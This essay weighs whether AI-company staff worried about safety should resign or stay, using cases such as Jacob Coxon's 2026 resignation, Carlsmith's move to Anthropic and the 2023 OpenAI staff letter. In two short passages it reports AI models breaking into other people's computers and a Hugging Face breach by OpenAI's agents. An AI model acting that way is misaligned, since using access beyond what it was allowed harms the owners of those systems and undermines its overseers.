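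But Coxon's remark can also be read to mean that people who put their heads down have stopped objecting, so nobody knows whether their company would have ignored them. Employees who object do sometimes change a company's decisions. OpenAI researchers raised the concerns that held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and angry employees helped to end the old exit agreements.

Those were single decisions, and there is less evidence that insiders can change a company's overall pace. The closest example is a letter from July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to slow down automated AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns. The more obvious cause of the pauses was that the companies' models had just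 broken into other people's computers.

Brundage relied on the claim that people who leave can do more outside. He thought warnings about AI's dangers are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". Meyer reports that Brundage had not decided whether to accept OpenAI's offers of funding and model access, because they might "compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that independent research would let him "have an impact on a wider scale", though companies usually say similar things about people who leave on good terms.

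Bengio does not think governments are on track to regulate AI sufficiently in time, so his argument depends more on where the leavers go. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. That is small by the standards of the companies he wants people to leave. By August, ChatGPT's ads alone were earning about five times that amount at an annual rate. Bengio used his warning to recruit as well, writing that LawZero lacks time "and people like you".

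Joe Benton made a stronger argument about law. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, which assesses AI companies from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that he was pessimistic about slowing AI down "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety frameworks against a minimum standard. He also pointed out that companies which agreed to hold back together could be liable under antitrust law. Persuading people inside Anthropic can't remove that risk, because only the government can give the companies legal cover.

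However, outside assessors depend on what the companies let them see. When METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI limited them to one week of its agents' activity. An employee who leaves to join METR gains independence but can no longer get information by asking coworkers in the office.

### The case for staying

People who defend staying argue that resignations remove the employees most likely to object, that less worried people replace them, and that what former employees know goes out of date.

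The fullest recent statement of the case comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in November 2025 left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, to join Anthropic and help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. Parts of his *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) read like a resignation letter. He thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence yet.

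He joined anyway, and his reasons are fairly direct objections to the case for leaving. Slowing AI down is mostly useful because it gives people time to learn how to make it safe, so someone has to do that work, and he did not want to rely entirely on a very long pause. A company at the frontier can also do some things better than outsiders can, such as showing rivals how to evaluate dangers and sharing credible evidence of them. That evidence could help bring about a slowdown. And even if a company does more harm than good overall, one person's work there may still do good.

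Carlsmith also tried to limit the drawbacks of working at Anthropic. Before he started, he negotiated terms for his writing. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to quit or to see the company's shares fall. If he could not write as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to quit. He acknowledged that too many safety researchers may already work at Anthropic, and said he was mostly "biting the bullet" on that.

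This argument is serious, but it is weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Carlsmith relied on Anthropic being unusually likely to do the useful things he listed, and said he would feel less comfortable at some of its competitors. People who stay may also fail to notice when it is time to leave. Bengio described his own past as "motivated reasoning", in which he believed whatever let him keep doing work he loved. Someone reasoning that way could find a good reason to stay each time one of his conditions for leaving was met. Writing the conditions down publicly, as Carlsmith did, at least lets other people point out when this happens.

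The worry about replacements is real but easy to exaggerate. Benton said his former colleagues fear that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Suppose a safety researcher has a 10 per cent chance each year of stopping a dangerous launch, and a replacement would have a 6 per cent chance. Leaving then lowers the chance by 4 percentage points, not 10, and is worthwhile if the researcher can achieve more than that outside the company.

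Replaceability also weakens the argument that resigning slows a company down. If the company can quickly hire someone equally good at training models, it loses almost no skill. The departure of a training expert who is hard to replace would delay the next model, but the departure of an equally scarce testing expert would delay it only if the company refused to launch without the tests.

Staying in order to keep worried people inside a company may also do little to slow it down. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, Anthropic already has plenty of worried people and is still racing. Marks attributed the race to commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, and one more worried employee would not change either.

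People who leave a company lose direct knowledge of its current work, but they can still describe promises it made while they were there. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and cannot say from experience how its staff handle GPT-6 Astra. But the former employees who went to court in 2025 could still describe what Altman had told them at a meeting in 2020.

### The threat that brought Altman back

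Employees most clearly forced OpenAI to change course when they threatened to leave but stayed. In November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

The threat worked because it was credible. Nearly everyone had signed it, and they would have given up little by leaving because Microsoft had jobs waiting. Their departure would have left the board in charge of an almost empty company, and the board knew exactly what it had to do to prevent that.

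The outcome the staff won in 2023 was one reason Kokotajlo quit. Employees can use a collective threat for whatever most of them want, whether or not the cause is good. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one for safety, because staff with equity had a financial interest in keeping OpenAI together then and would have one in opposing a long pause now.

It would also be harder to organise, because the same share of the 4,500 people who worked at OpenAI in July 2026 would be about 4,100. A much smaller group might be enough if the company could not train or launch a model without them, but no such group has publicly tried.

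### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon shows how much one person can do. He was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X, writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

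The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as for Leike's resignation, which would have had about six million.

Coxon had very little new information. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Surveys had shown for years that many AI researchers saw some chance of human extinction.

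He did have credibility. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, but his criticism could only lower its value. This supports Brundage's view that people more readily believe a warning from outside the industry. OpenAI had published several posts expressing worry the weekend before. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) explained that readers discount such posts because a company may be marketing its product, shifting blame or seeking rules that suit it.

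Timing probably mattered even more. Leike had better evidence than Coxon and a more specific complaint, but got a small fraction of the attention. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September, the Hugging Face breach and AI's striking results in mathematics had made people more receptive to such warnings. Coxon seems to have had no idea how people would react.

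Coxon also had help from people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Readers who suspected that a recent recruit had misunderstood the company could now see two of its senior safety staff confirming his main point. Coxon needed that confirmation, and without him Hubinger and Marks would not have had the audience.

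Politicians responded almost at once. Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, wrote that dozens of them, in the United States and abroad, called for new rules. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which he introduced that month. The bill has not become law, and Sanders had been calling for AI regulation before Coxon resigned. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, noted that the chief executives of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, which kept attention on the subject. So Coxon deserves much of the credit for the surge of attention but only some for the political response.

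According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but then published a plan to keep building. Amodei could agree easily because the charge was general. A company can accept that the industry is in a dangerous race and keep building, but it would find it harder to accept that it had broken a particular promise and do nothing.

### What dissent costs inside

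Hubinger and Marks publicly criticised their employer's whole enterprise while still working there. Staff at OpenAI have reason to be more nervous about doing so, although the company officially attributed its best-known dismissals to the handling of information, not to dissent.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He had also told the board in a memo that OpenAI's security was inadequate, and he said the company told him this memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for raising these concerns.

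Both accounts could be partly true. A company may dismiss someone for a real breach that it would have forgiven in an employee who had caused less trouble. To judge, outsiders would need to see the document and know how OpenAI treated others who shared similar ones.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is just as hard to judge because, as Achiam objected, outsiders do not know what kind of information the researchers allegedly mishandled. If they passed on security details that a criminal could use, almost any company would have fired them. If they showed an outside expert evidence of a safety failure, OpenAI punished something close to what the *Right to Warn* letter asked it to protect. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the firings and Robinson's resignation.

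Colleagues who do not know which version is right will probably be cautious. That weakens dissent inside the company even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because people stop asking outsiders for advice or putting awkward things in writing. Leaving solves only part of this problem, because former employees can criticise OpenAI but must still keep its secrets.

### When each course works better

Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for change, but concluded that he and his colleagues had been too busy to try. Whether it is better to stay or leave depends on a few things that someone in his position can often find out before deciding.

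| Action | Who took part | Timing | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, 2023 | Over 700 of about 770 staff | Within days of the firing | Reinstate Altman | Met within days |
| Exit papers, 2024 | Several former employees, then angry staff | As the press published the documents | Drop the ban on criticism | Mostly met within a week |
| Letter on military AI, 2026 | Perhaps 60 at OpenAI | As OpenAI made its deal | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Not met, though wording improved |
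| Kalinowski, 2026 | One | After OpenAI improved the terms | None stated | No documented change |
| Coxon, 2026 | One, backed by two colleagues | After a summer of AI incidents | Stop racing, in effect | Enormous attention |

Staying is more likely to work when many colleagues agree, the company needs them soon, and they want something it can grant. They should threaten to leave before doing so, because a company has no reason to bargain with people who have already gone. Staying also makes sense for someone who can delay a launch and would be replaced by someone less willing to do so, provided they use that power. An employee who has raised the same objection for two years without result should probably expect no result in the third.

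Leaving looks better for someone who is easy to replace, has little influence inside the company and has something to tell the public. Coxon fits this description well. Anthropic could presumably find another pretraining researcher, so his influence came almost entirely from what he said when he left. It helps to leave when people are already paying attention, but nobody can count on the reception he got, since many people had resigned with similar warnings before him and most of the world never heard of them.

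Making a specific demand helps whether an employee leaves or stays. Kalinowski made none, so OpenAI could reply by restating its red lines. If she had asked for an independent review of the Pentagon contract, the company might well have refused, but it would have had to explain why.
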